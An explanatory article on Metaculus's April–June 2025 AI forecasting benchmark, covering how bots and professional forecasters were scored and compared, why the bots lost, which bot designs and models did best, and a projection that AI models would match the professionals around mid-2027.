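# Metaculus's second-quarter 2025 AI forecasting tournament and the projected date when bots match professional forecasters

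## How does Metaculus compare bots with professional forecasters?

Metaculus is an online platform where people and computer programs assign probabilities to future events. It scores each forecast for accuracy once the outcome is known. Since July 2024 Metaculus has also run tournaments for bots, programs that use one or more large language models (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) to research a question and submit a forecast without human help. The fourth tournament, which ran from April to June 2025, compared the combined forecast of ten leading bots with that of ten paid professionals. The professionals won by a wider margin than in any earlier tournament. Metaculus published the design and results in October 2025 as *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*.

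### Questions that nobody can answer yet

A quicker way to test a forecasting bot is to give it old questions and compare its answers with what happened. But the language model's training text may already contain the outcome, and telling the model to forget it does not work well. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's synthesis of research on forecasting bots, cites a paper that found a 52% gap in error scores when models had to pretend not to know an outcome. The bot's searches can also reveal the outcome, because a search engine limited to articles from before a certain day sometimes returns pages with the wrong date. The synthesis names this as a plausible flaw in one study whose bot seemed to match the human crowd on 177 old Metaculus questions. A later informal check on different questions did not reproduce that result.

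Questions about events that have yet to happen prevent both leaks, since no training text or web page can contain the answer. Metaculus also writes new questions for every tournament, so bot makers cannot tune their programs to a fixed test, as Metaculus stressed in its 2024 account of the method. This approach limits the sample size, because the organisers have to wait for the outcomes and one quarter yields a few hundred questions at most.

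Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* described four quarterly contests, each with $30,000 in prizes, the first opening on 8 July 2024. The two 2024 contests used only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025.

### The tournament of April to June 2025

Fifty-four bot makers entered, and Metaculus added 42 bots of its own, called Metac Bots, which could not win prizes. Metaculus kept these bots simple on purpose. Each one runs an internet search, feeds the results to a language model with a prompt of about thirty lines, collects five forecasts and submits a combination of them. For a binary question, the model must first write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and then give a probability. All 42 bots shared this prompt and differed mainly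 in the language model, so their results can also be used to compare models. Metaculus left its bots unchanged for the whole quarter, while outside makers could rewrite theirs during it.

Metaculus scored the bots on 348 questions. It launched about fifty a week, one every two hours, day and night, and closed each before opening the next. Binary questions made up 58% of the total, numeric questions 21% and multiple-choice questions 21%. A numeric question, such as how many measles cases there will be, requires a probability distribution over a range of values. The topics included geopolitics, economics, sport and technology. Of the binary questions, 80% resolved No, compared with about 70% usually on the site.

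Each maker's share of the prize money was proportional to the square of the bot's total score for accuracy. A skipped question added nothing to that total, so makers had an incentive to have their bots answer every question. Nineteen makers won prize money after Metaculus checked their code and comments against the rules, according to Metaculus's *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025).

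Ten Pro Forecasters, or Pros, provided the human forecasts. Metaculus selects Pros for an excellent forecasting record and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly, and it pays them, partly to make sure the questions get enough human attention. Every current Pro has forecast at least 176 questions that have since resolved, and the median Pro has forecast more than 900. Metaculus estimates that all current Pros have ranked in the top 0.1% of forecasters on the platform. In this tournament, the ten Pros had two days for each question and worked in a private area of the site, where they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments.

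The ten Pros answered a sample of 100 questions because they could not give all 348 bot questions enough attention. Metaculus drew the sample at random from each week's bot questions, with some constraints to spread out the schedule. In the previous quarter, staff had picked the Pro questions by hand. Metaculus later annulled four of the 100 questions, and three more had problems in the matching between the two tournaments. The comparison therefore uses 93 questions: 55 binary, 21 numeric and 17 multiple-choice.

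### From a probability to a score

Every Metaculus score is based on a logarithm. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the log score of a forecast as ln(P), the natural logarithm of the probability P that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of 1 scores 0. Any lower probability gives a negative score, and a probability of 0 gives minus infinity.

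It may seem simpler to use P itself as the score, but that rewards exaggeration. Take the question of whether a fair die will show a six, where the honest answer is about 17%. If P were the score, a forecaster who said 17% would average 0.72 and one who said 5% would average 0.80. Under the log score the honest forecaster averages −0.45, against −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%. This holds generally. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q expects a score of

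p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q),

and the slope of this expression, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only where q = p. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". It comes with a harsh penalty for overconfidence: moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and costs 2.3 if not.

Log scores alone cannot be compared fairly across questions, because some questions are much harder than others. To adjust for this, the Peer score subtracts the average log score of everyone else on the same question from a forecaster's log score, then multiplies the result by 100. A score of zero is average, and the Peer scores on a question add up to zero. A *spot* peer score uses only the forecasts standing at one moment, which in these tournaments is when the question closes.

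The head-to-head score is the spot peer score with only two participants. "Everybody else" shrinks to one opponent, so for a binary question that resolves Yes the formula becomes

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b / p),

where b is now the bot team's probability of Yes and p the Pro team's. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* gives the formula in this form. If the question resolves No, 1 − b and 1 − p take the place of b and p.

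Suppose the bots forecast 65%, the Pros forecast 80%, and the answer is Yes. The ratio is 0.65/0.80 = 0.8125, its logarithm is −0.208, and the bots score −20.8. If the answer had been No, the ratio would have been 0.35/0.20 and the bots would have scored +56.0. Over many such questions, the bots would lose 5.4 points on average if the true probability was 80%, and gain 6.1 if it was 65%. A single question is weak evidence of which team forecasts better, because the better forecast often scores worse. An average of −20 on binary questions means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about four-fifths of the probability the Pros gave it.

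Multiple-choice questions work the same way, with b and p standing for the probabilities assigned to the option that occurred. For numeric questions, Metaculus compares the height of each side's probability curve at the true value, because the probability of any exact value on a continuous scale is zero. It scales the curves so that a flat curve across the whole range has a height of about 1, and it adds 0.01 to every curve to prevent extreme scores. If the true value falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores the forecast as a binary prediction of whether the value would pass that end of the range.

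Metaculus's current *Scores FAQ* halves numeric Baseline scores, which measure a forecast against pure chance, to keep them in line with binary ones. Its general formula for Peer scores doesn't include this halving, but the maximum score implies it. Curve heights can range from 0.01 to about 35, which would allow differences of up to 100 × ln(3,500), or 816 points, but the FAQ gives a maximum of 408. The head-to-head scores presumably follow the same convention. If so, bots whose curve has a height of 2 where the Pros' curve has a height of 4 would score about −35 instead of −69.

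### From twenty forecasters to two teams

Before computing these scores, Metaculus merges each side's forecasts into one. For binary questions it takes the median, which with ten members is halfway between the fifth and sixth forecasts. For multiple choice questions it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For numeric questions it averages the probability curves. It leaves out any member who missed the question. Metaculus calculates its Community Prediction, the public summary of all forecasts on a question, the same way, but gives recent forecasts more weight.

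The median matters a good deal for bots because one terrible forecast can ruin a single bot's total but hardly moves the median of ten. In the first tournament, Metaculus noticed that its own bots did very well more than 90% of the time and made catastrophically bad forecasts the rest of the time. One bot gave a 99% probability that Tim Walz would stop being the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, because it had not learned from its news source that he was the candidate.

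The Pro team consists of all ten Pros. The ten bots had to be chosen from 96, and with that many entrants some will do well by luck. Metaculus gives the example of 100 fair coins, each tossed five times. About three of them will come up heads every time. Picking the bots that did best on the 93 shared questions, and then reporting their results on those same questions, would be like declaring those three coins biased. Metaculus therefore ranked the bots on the other 255 questions, which the Pros had not answered, and chose the ten with the highest summed spot peer scores. The Pros had similarly qualified through their earlier records.

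Two details of the ranking further reduce the role of luck. Ranking bots by total score instead of average score keeps out a bot that got lucky on a handful of questions. Some bot-only questions also have a weight below 1, because forecasts on related questions tend to be right or wrong together. Under the 2024 version of the rule, each question in a group of N related ones had the weight log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three related questions counted half each. All questions shared with the Pros count fully.

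The team had seven outside bots and three Metac Bots. Ten is a somewhat arbitrary number, and Metaculus has not always used it. In 2024 it chose the group of up to ten top bots whose median forecast was most accurate on the bot-only questions. *Can AI Outpredict Humans*, a Metaculus paper, describes the resulting team of nine in the third quarter. Metaculus reported that the same method selected a single bot in the fourth. It began simply using the top ten in early 2025. Ten seems a reasonable choice, because when Metaculus tried different sizes on its spring 2026 data, teams of two to ten bots performed about equally well and much larger ones did worse.

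Finally, Metaculus averages the 93 head-to-head scores and calculates a 95% confidence interval using a t-test, the standard check on whether an average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Forecasting scores have more extreme values than the test assumes, but Metaculus got similar intervals in 2024 when it resampled its data many times.

### How even was the contest?

The Pros had two days to forecast and the bots had two hours, but the difference was probably less lopsided than it sounds. A program can repeat its searches and prompts many times in two hours, and no panel of humans could cover questions that open and close in the middle of the night. The order of the two windows could matter more, since whoever forecasts later sees later news. In the spring 2026 tournament, the bots forecast during the final hour and a half of the Pros' time, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval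 Spring Results*. The 2025 write-up does not give the order.

The Pros' larger advantage is discussion. They could notice a colleague's outlying forecast, ask about it and change their own minds. The bots did not communicate, and Metaculus combined their forecasts only afterwards. Some Pros told Metaculus that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's forecasting patterns had helped them more than AI tools had. They were allowed to use such tools, so the human side was not purely human. Allowing discussion is defensible if the aim is to set the highest human benchmark available, which was the stated purpose of the Pro tournament. But the head-to-head score then compares a practised, cooperating team with the median forecast of bots that worked separately, and some of any gap may come from cooperation rather than better individual judgment.

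The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. If they could have, their best strategy would have been to copy them, and the score would have drifted towards zero whatever the bots' own ability. Bots could still look elsewhere for human opinion. Of the 19 makers who answered a survey after the tournament, seven had their bots check similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets, which the Pros could also do.

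The interface through which bots submit forecasts favoured them by rejecting numeric forecasts that put little or no probability inside the question's range, so a bot that made this error avoided a very low score. Metaculus points out that its website does not let humans enter forecasts that bad either. The mistake was easy to make that quarter because the prompt for the Metac Bots did not mention the upper and lower bounds. The effect on the team comparison should be small. If one of ten bots puts no probability near the true value, the team's average curve there is a tenth lower than it would be without that bot. This reduces the team's score on that question by about five points on the halved numeric scale, or eleven without the halving.

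Many of the bots shared code for reading the models' answers, and a bug in that code affected eight multiple-choice questions. Metaculus relaunched those questions.

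## Did the bots lose, and was the gap closing?

The bots clearly lost. Their team's average head-to-head score over the 93 shared questions was −20.03 (95% confidence interval −28.63 to −11.41). If the two teams had been equally accurate, the Pros would have had a lead this large by chance in about one in 100,000 such tournaments (one-sided p = 0.00001). The results also showed no sign that the gap was closing. The measured gap was wider than in any of the three earlier tournaments, but all four tournaments were too small to show whether the true gap was growing, shrinking or staying the same.

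### The size of the defeat

After the first tournament, Metaculus illustrated such scores with a series of events that each have a true probability of 50%. Someone who randomly answers 28% or 72% would average −11.3 against a perfect forecaster, who always answers 50%. By the same arithmetic, a score of −20 corresponds to randomly answering 21% or 79%. The bots still beat the Pros on many individual questions. The scores spread widely on both sides of zero but clustered around it slightly more than in earlier quarters.

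Metaculus also used the same 93 questions to simulate a contest in which every Pro and every bot competed individually. The Pros took the first ten places, and the best bot, which ran OpenAI's o3, came 11th. So the Pro team did not win just because a few strong members made up for weak ones. But the Pros could read one another's forecasts, so their scores probably rose and fell together, and the ten results are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

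The bot team scored −14.8 on the 55 binary questions, −23.2 on the 21 numeric questions and −32.9 on the 17 multiple-choice questions. Multiple choice made up 18% of the questions but 30% of the bots' total deficit. With only 17 questions, the margin of error on −32.9 is about 20 points either way, assuming these scores vary as much as the scores overall. The weakness is probably real, though, because it also appeared in the first quarter of 2025. The bot team scored −37.5 on 24 multiple-choice questions that quarter, compared with −9.8 on binary and −8.7 on numeric ones, according to Metaculus.

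Some of the trouble with these formats was technical. One bot maker told Metaculus that about 30% of the bot's individual runs on numeric and multiple-choice questions failed, compared with 3% on binary ones. A typical error was listing values in the wrong order. Another maker's biggest loss came from a units error involving millions on a numeric question.

### Four tournaments side by side

| Tournament | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval | Shared questions | Bots in the team | Question types |
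|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 113 (weighted) | 9 | Binary |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 96 (weighted) | 1 | Binary |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 96 | 10 | Binary, numeric, multiple choice |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 93 | 10 | Binary, numeric, multiple choice |

When the series began, Metaculus expected the gap to narrow over time, and it said in the title of its write-up for the fourth quarter of 2024 that bots were closing the gap. Readers objected that a move from −11.3 to −8.9 was well within the noise, and a Metaculus staff member conceded that the title was "a bit dramatic". The next two scores were both lower. In a question opened in July 2024, Metaculus had asked forecasters on its site whether the top bot would outscore the Pros' combined forecast in at least one quarterly contest by the middle of 2025. They put the chance at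 19%, and it did not happen.

The fourth quarter of 2024 is the only one in which Metaculus did not find a statistically significant Pro lead. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of test. Metaculus published a two-sided p-value of 0.079 for that quarter, but a one-sided value for the second quarter of 2025. A one-sided test here tests only for a Pro lead, and its p-value is half the two-sided one when the Pros were ahead. The one-sided value for the fourth quarter would be about 0.04, which makes that quarter look less like an exception.

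The method also changed between tournaments. The team in the third quarter of 2024 had nine bots because of a calculation error. The rule should have selected ten, though Metaculus says this made no material difference. In the fourth quarter the rule selected only pgodzinai, a bot by the software engineer Phil Godzin, so the −8.9 is the score of one bot, while the other three scores are for groups. On the bot-only questions, pgodzinai had a Baseline score (accuracy measured against pure chance) of 29.0, compared with 26.3 for the median of the top ten bots. That lead is narrow and comes from the same questions used for the selection, so luck may have contributed to it.

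Metaculus also changed how it chose the shared questions. It gave the Pros slightly harder questions in the fourth quarter of 2024, picked questions for variety the next quarter, and then switched to a random draw. Head-to-head scores only partly adjust for difficulty. When an outcome is almost certain, both teams usually predict it confidently and neither can gain much on the other, so a set with many easy questions tends to shrink the gap.

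### Did harder question types widen the gap?

Metaculus's leading explanation for the lower scores in 2025 is that it added numeric and multiple-choice questions that year. This could explain the whole drop in the first quarter, because the score on binary questions, −9.8, was between the two results from 2024.

The new question types explain less of the second-quarter result, because the binary score of −14.8 was also below both 2024 results. The overall score fell by 11.1 points from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. Binary questions alone would have produced a fall of 5.9 points, and the other two types added 5.2, a little under half of the drop. The new types also can't explain the further decline from the first quarter of 2025 to the second, because multiple-choice questions became rarer. With the first quarter's mix of types, the second-quarter score would have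 been even lower, at about −21.3.

The binary questions differed somewhat between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 Metaculus turned many numeric and multiple-choice questions into sets of yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether the total value of all cryptocurrencies would be more than $1.5 trillion, more than $2 trillion, or between the two. The probabilities of the second and third outcomes should add up to that of the first. In the third quarter of that year, the bot team's sum was on average 1.24 times what it should have been, and the Pro team's was 1.02 times. Numeric and multiple-choice formats enforce this consistency automatically, so bots should have had fewer chances to make such errors in 2025. This makes the decline on binary questions harder to attribute to the change in format.

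There may be nothing to explain, however. If binary scores vary as much as the others, the standard error of the 5.9-point fall is about 7.5 points. (The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate.)

### Did the Pros improve?

A head-to-head score can fall because the bots get worse or because the Pros get better. Metaculus thinks the Pros got better because they practised together and gained access to better AI tools. The Pros it asked gave more credit to the teamwork than to the tools.

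The separate evidence on each side's skill comes from 2024. Metaculus measured how far each team's average forecast on questions that resolved Yes exceeded its average on questions that resolved No. A forecaster who knows nothing useful would show no difference. The Pro team's difference rose from 36 percentage points in the third quarter to 44 in the fourth, although Metaculus had deliberately asked more uncertain questions. The bots' difference rose from 21 to 26. These figures are consistent with both sides improving and the Pros improving more. But the bot figures compare a median of nine bots with a single bot, and medians tend to be less extreme. The head-to-head gap also narrowed slightly between those quarters, so the measure is a poor guide to why that gap widened later.

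As evidence that AI tools helped the Pros, Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate. The Pros probably gained less, since they were already far better than most forecasters. The experiment also measured the benefit of having an assistant, but AI tools would explain a widening gap only if that benefit grew between late 2024 and mid-2025, and by more than the bots gained from the same progress in AI. Teamwork is a more plausible explanation because the bots had no equivalent, though the evidence for it is the Pros' own impressions.

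### Using an old bot as a yardstick

To find out whether the bots themselves had improved, Metaculus used its Metac Bot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as a benchmark, since it took part in all four tournaments with nearly the same prompt. If this bot keeps falling in the rankings, the others have presumably improved. A Metac Bot based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides a second comparison.

| Tournament | Bots in the ranking | GPT-4o bot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot |
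|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | 4th | 13th |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | 17th | 42nd |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | 44th | 34th |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | 82nd | 54th |

The GPT-4o bot's decline looks less steady after adjusting for the size of the field. It finished ahead of 93% of the field in the first tournament, then 61%, 2% and 15%. The slight recovery came in the second quarter of 2025, when Metaculus itself entered 42 bots, some of them based on weak models. The Claude bot finished ahead of 76%, 5%, 24% and 44%. It fell sharply at the end of 2024 and then rose for two quarters, whereas a fixed bot should lose ground as the field improves.

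Ranks are a poor measure for other reasons too. Each bot starts with zero points, which puts it in the middle of the table, so a bot that joins late can outrank one that has forecast badly all quarter. Ranks also depend on small scoring choices. Partway through the first tournament, the GPT-4o bot was 13th if all questions counted equally and 6th if related questions counted less. The Claude bot had the best record of any bot against the Pros but ranked 40th among the bots, partly because it lost 383 points on a single question, about a music award, that the Pros had not answered.

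In the fourth quarter of 2024, the GPT-4o bot averaged 1.3 points per question relative to the other bots (95% interval −3.6 to 6.1). The following quarter it averaged −5.53 (−9.60 to −1.46), according to Wilson and Bash's report for Metaculus. Those intervals imply a standard error of about 3.2 for the 6.8-point fall, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The field probably improved relative to this bot, although the new question types may have contributed to the fall.

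The bot used as a yardstick did not stay exactly the same. OpenAI slightly changed GPT-4o, and Metaculus adjusted the prompt and, after the first tournament, switched the bot's news source from Perplexity to AskNews. Metaculus believed the switch improved its bots, so the switch can't easily explain the drop from 4th to 17th. The model's training data also grew older, which hurts forecasts. Metaculus cites a benchmark on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. Spread evenly, that would be about 4% over the nine months between the first tournament and the fourth. Fresh news reduces the effect, so ageing was probably a minor factor.

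A larger problem is that this measure covers the whole field, while the bot team contains only the top ten. The typical bot could improve without the top ten improving at all if, for instance, more makers adopted newer models. Even real progress at the top would not show whether the gap to the Pros had narrowed, because the Pros did not compete in those rankings. Metaculus sees weak evidence that bots improved on binary questions while the Pros improved too, and says it cannot be sure of much about how the bots changed.

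### Why no trend could be established

The four confidence intervals overlap heavily. All of them include −15, and Metaculus points out that the true score could have been −15 throughout. The published figures bear this out. An average of the four scores that gives more weight to the more precise ones is −14.9, with a 95% interval from about −19.8 to −10.1. If the true score had stayed at that level, chance would produce differences between quarters at least as large as the observed ones about 31% of the time. (These calculations, like those below, derive the standard errors from Metaculus's published intervals.)

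The strongest evidence for a decline comes from comparing only the highest and lowest scores. The drop from −8.9 to −20.0 is 11.1 points, with a standard error of about 6.6, so the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 24 points to a rise of about 2. This comparison still overstates the evidence, because the two most extreme of four results are likely to be far apart.

A straight line through all four scores falls by about 3.6 points per quarter, with an interval from −7.8 to +0.6. This suggests that the bots were not catching up quickly on the questions Metaculus asked, but it doesn't isolate the change in their ability relative to the Pros', because question types and team selection also changed over the period. Metaculus wrote in 2026 that the lack of a clear trend was surprising.

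One question from late 2024, on whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year, shows why the results are so noisy. The Pros forecast 72%. The bot pgodzinai forecast 3%, apparently because it put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion when the true figure was $3.6 trillion. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points despite the apparent error. Had Nvidia finished first, the bot would have lost 318 points. If the question carried full weight, that outcome alone would have moved the bot's average for the quarter from −8.9 to about −13.5.

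In the second quarter of 2025, head-to-head scores had a standard deviation of about 42 points per question. With 93 questions in each of two tournaments, a true change of 5 points would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only about 13% of the time. A change would have to be about 17 points, nearly the whole gap between the bots and the Pros, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a 5-point change with the same probability would take roughly 1,100 shared questions per tournament, and the ten Pros answered about 100.

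## Which bots did best, and why?

Panshul42 won the tournament with a total score of 5,899, earning its maker $7,550. Metaculus's own metac-o3 came second with 5,131, although it had far less scaffolding. Scaffolding is everything a maker builds around a language model, such as search steps, prompts and the combining of several forecasts. Metaculus concluded that accuracy depended mainly on the model. That conclusion weakened over the following year, as most makers adopted strong models and the best scaffolded bots pulled ahead of Metaculus's simple ones.

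### An elaborate winner and a simple runner-up

For each question, Panshul42 first had a language model write search queries. It then collected web pages and news articles and wrote two research reports. One covered the "outside view", meaning how often similar things had happened, and the other covered the "inside view", meaning the particulars of the case. If the question was whether a coalition government would fall within three months, the first report might cover how often such governments fall in that time, and the second might cover the coalition's current quarrels.

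The maker first used ready-made AI research services for these reports. He later switched to an agentic search of six or seven steps, in which the model can use what it has found to decide what to look up next. This version ran Google searches and extracted the text of the pages itself.

The bot then made five forecasts, two with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (later Sonnet 4), two with OpenAI's o4-mini and one with OpenAI's o3. According to *Forecasting Bot Q2*, Panshul42's description of the published code, some prompts steered the models towards historical rates and others towards the causes at work. The bot submitted a weighted average in which o3's forecast counted double, giving it a third of the total weight.

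The runner-up, metac-o3, was a standard Metac Bot that used one AskNews search, the short shared prompt and five combined runs. The prompt included a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which was useful in a quarter when most binary questions resolved No.

The winner's lead of 768 points comes to about two points per question. Metaculus found that the error bars on the two bots' average scores overlapped considerably, so the tournament does not show that the more elaborate bot was better. The leader also varied by question type. When Metaculus announced the winners, it reported that metac-o3 came first on multiple-choice questions and a bot from the company Lightning Rod Labs came first on numeric ones.

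### One prompt, many models

To compare models, Metaculus rescored its 42 Metac Bots as if they had competed only against one another. The o3 bot came first, significantly ahead of the best bot that used a different model. Metaculus judged DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini on its high reasoning setting to be the best value for money.

Some models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. More reasoning helped o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but o3 did worse on its high setting than on its normal one. The o3 result may have been chance. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight other pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning effort, and the bot with more reasoning scored higher in every pair. If effort made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, but the pairs were not fully independent because they answered the same questions.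 The largest reported difference was for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which averaged 11.3 points with high effort and 4.6 without.

The choice of search service mattered less. AskNews gave the best results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but the third best with DeepSeek-R1, and most of the error bars overlapped a lot.

### Why Metaculus credited the model

The best Metac Bot placed 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four tournaments. Its scaffolding hardly changed, but it used a newer model each time. The bot that kept GPT-4o fell in the rankings. Metaculus found that few outside bots beat the Metac Bot that used the same model.

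The clearest exception was TomL2bot, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 3,288 (8th place), while the plain Gemini bot scored 1,535 (18th). Its maker, a former Metaculus employee who had written the original Metac Bot prompts, spent 41–80 hours on the bot, mostly improving the final prompt, and checked its outputs by hand. He also combined several forecasts and capped the probabilities to limit the points lost to any one overconfident mistake. TomL2bot averaged 9.5 points per question and the plain bot 4.6. If the errors in the two averages were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven.

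The effects of model choice and scaffolding can be compared roughly using the bots' total scores. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with o3 in the same simple bot added 3,596 points, about twice the 1,753 points that TomL2bot's scaffolding added to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Panshul42 finished 768 points ahead of plain o3.

The weak point in Metaculus's argument is that few makers had tried elaborate scaffolding on the best model. When Metaculus offered makers credits to pay for models, few asked for o3, apparently because it was expensive. Wilson and Bash had the same problem in the previous quarter, when they also credited the model even though most participants had avoided o1 because of its cost. Metaculus acknowledged that very good scaffolding might be rare and not yet found, but it still leaned towards the model as the main factor.

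A later test of prompts gave some support to that view. Metaculus (2026) reports that in live forecasting in fall 2025, an automatically optimised prompt for GPT-4.1 averaged 2.8 points per question, against 4.7 for the ordinary prompt. Metaculus had optimised the prompt to match the Community Prediction, and it did better than the ordinary prompt on that measure. The test shows how hard it is to find a better prompt, but it is weaker evidence about the value of better research or of combining forecasts.

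### What the prize winners had in common

The 19 prize-winning bot makers had to fill in a survey about their methods. Metaculus compared their answers with their total scores, adjusted for the share of questions each bot had answered. Makers who combined several forecasts scored 1,799 points more on average than those who did not (95% interval 1,017 to 2,582), or about five points per question. One maker reported that five runs of o4-mini easily beat a single run of o1, the model behind the previous quarter's winning bot. Another, who had submitted single forecasts, thought combining several would have helped.

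Testing a bot on custom questions was associated with an even larger difference, 2,216 points. But the survey item was ambiguous. Metaculus meant questions that bot makers had written themselves, and at least one respondent seems to have counted existing Metaculus questions run through a private test. Checking outputs by hand was associated with 1,041 more points, but the interval included zero.

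Development time had a correlation of only 0.20 with score. With 19 respondents, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, so extra work could still have helped substantially. The number of model calls per question had a correlation of 0.40 with score, which is also compatible with no relationship. Metaculus suggested that makers who combined forecasts simply needed more calls.

Students and hobbyists made the top three outside bots, ahead of three commercial entries. Panshul42 led clearly with an adjusted score of 6,256, followed by pgodzinai with 4,837 after only 16–40 hours of work. The rest were close. Third-place CumulativeBot scored 4,223 and the best commercial entry, goodheart_labs, scored 4,107, a difference of about a third of a point per question. A small budget did not prevent a top finish, but these results are weak evidence that hobbyists were better than companies.

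All these comparisons exclude makers who won nothing, so the survey can't show whether many unsuccessful bots also combined forecasts. Makers who combined forecasts may also have been more careful in other ways, so the 1,799-point difference does not measure the effect of combining alone.

Metaculus's later surveys included some makers who had not won prizes. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* covers spring 2026.

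| Practice | Q2 2025 (19 winners) | Fall 2025 (39 makers) | Spring 2026 (up to 42 bots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining forecasts | +1,799 points | 86% of winners did it | r = −0.19 |
| Development time | r = 0.20 | r = 0.08 | r = 0.32 |
| Model calls per question | r = 0.40 | Winners about 28, others 7 | r = 0.20 |
| Checking outputs by hand | +1,041 points | 66% of winners did it | r = 0.00 |
| Capping forecasts | not reported | r = 0.48 among winners | r = −0.03 |

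(Here r is the correlation with a bot's score.)

The spring survey tested 33 features. Four had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two, and none remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. The negative figure for combining forecasts does not show that the practice is harmful. If most serious bot makers had adopted it by then, as the winners had in the fall, the survey had few bots without it for comparison. But the benefits of capping forecasts and checking outputs by hand look less certain than they did in the earlier surveys.

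### Once most makers had strong models

By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 surveyed bot makers used a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Metaculus noted when it announced the survey that scaffolding had more influence on the rankings because the models differed less. The top five bots beat plain bots by 5 to 11 points per question. The plain bots also ran OpenAI's GPT-5, so this comparison mostly isolates the effect of scaffolding.

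Frontier models in simple bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's leaderboard, so Metaculus estimated that the gain from good scaffolding equaled around nine months of model progress. That estimate corresponds to a gain of 8 points, the midpoint of the range. At the same rate, the whole range corresponds to 5.6 to 12.2 months.

The estimate probably overstates the benefit of scaffolding somewhat, because the top five of 134 bots were likely helped by luck. It also describes only the best scaffolding, since the top plain bot came 14th, ahead of about 90% of the field. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) adds that the nine months apply "only on top of the right model".

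The rate of model progress is uncertain too. In spring 2026 the plain o3 bot was still fourth among 65 Metac Bots, with 8.5 points, while the leader, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, had 11.3. OpenAI had released the two models about seven months apart, which implies progress of only 0.4 points a month. At that rate, a gain of 5 to 11 points would equal one to two years of progress. The error bars on this single comparison also include 0.9 points a month, so nine months is a rough figure.

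Spring 2026 was the first tournament in which no Metac Bot reached the top ten. The best one came 18th of 173. A year earlier, only Panshul42 had finished ahead of the best Metac Bot, metac-o3. Metaculus attributes the change to better scaffolding, but newer models may explain part of it. Metaculus left its bots unchanged all season, and none of its twelve best ran GPT-5.4. Nine of the ten top-scoring makers in the survey used that model, and using it correlated more strongly with score than any other feature did (0.42).

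The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, resembled Panshul42 in design. Its maker said it ran several kinds of research in parallel, took screenshots of the web pages that would settle a question, and combined multiple forecasts. But some makers favoured simpler bots. *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* includes an AI analysis of 37 makers' answers, and the first theme it lists is "Simplicity beats complexity", though many of those makers had no way to test their opinions properly.

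Some makers did well repeatedly, which suggests that their success was not just luck. Of the seven outside bots in the mid-2025 bot team, three (pgodzinai, manticAI and CumulativeBot) were in the top ten again in spring 2026. If seven bots were picked at random from the 111 outside entrants, fewer than one would be in the top ten on average. But skill in this contest includes choosing and paying for good models, so these repeat successes do not show how much the scaffolding contributed.

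## When were bots projected to match the Pros, and what happened?

When Metaculus published the second-quarter results in October 2025, it saw no trend in the gap between bots and Pros and did not project when bots would catch up. In May 2026, Metaculus projected in its synthesis of forecasting research that single AI models given one simple prompt would overtake the Pros around June 2027. Four months later, it reported that a team of the best custom bots had already come within about a point of the Pro team.

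### A straight line to June 2027

The projection comes from the model leaderboard of FutureEval, Metaculus's current name for its AI forecasting benchmark, rather than from the tournament scores discussed so far. Metaculus runs each major model as a Metac Bot, with a fixed prompt and usually a news search, on most open questions on its site. It calculates a skill score for each model from differences in log scores, which allows comparisons between models that answered different questions. GPT-4o's score is defined as zero. Only forecasts from a model's first year count, because models get worse as their training data ages.

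Metaculus then plots the scores against the models' release dates and fits a line through the frontier models, meaning those that set a new best score. The line rises by about 0.9 points a month. The Pros' score is a horizontal line on the same graph, and the projected date is where the two lines cross.

In a version of the leaderboard from the first half of 2026, on Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with 19.5 points, and the Pros had 36.0. At 0.9 points a month, the 16.5-point gap takes about 18 months to close. Because the graph shows release dates, the count starts in November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. A company would therefore release a model as good as the Pros in roughly June 2027, and the scores to confirm it would come some months later, after enough questions had resolved.

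Metaculus compares the gap between bots and Pros to the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. OpenAI released those two models 18 months apart, so the projection depends on roughly as much progress in another 18 months.

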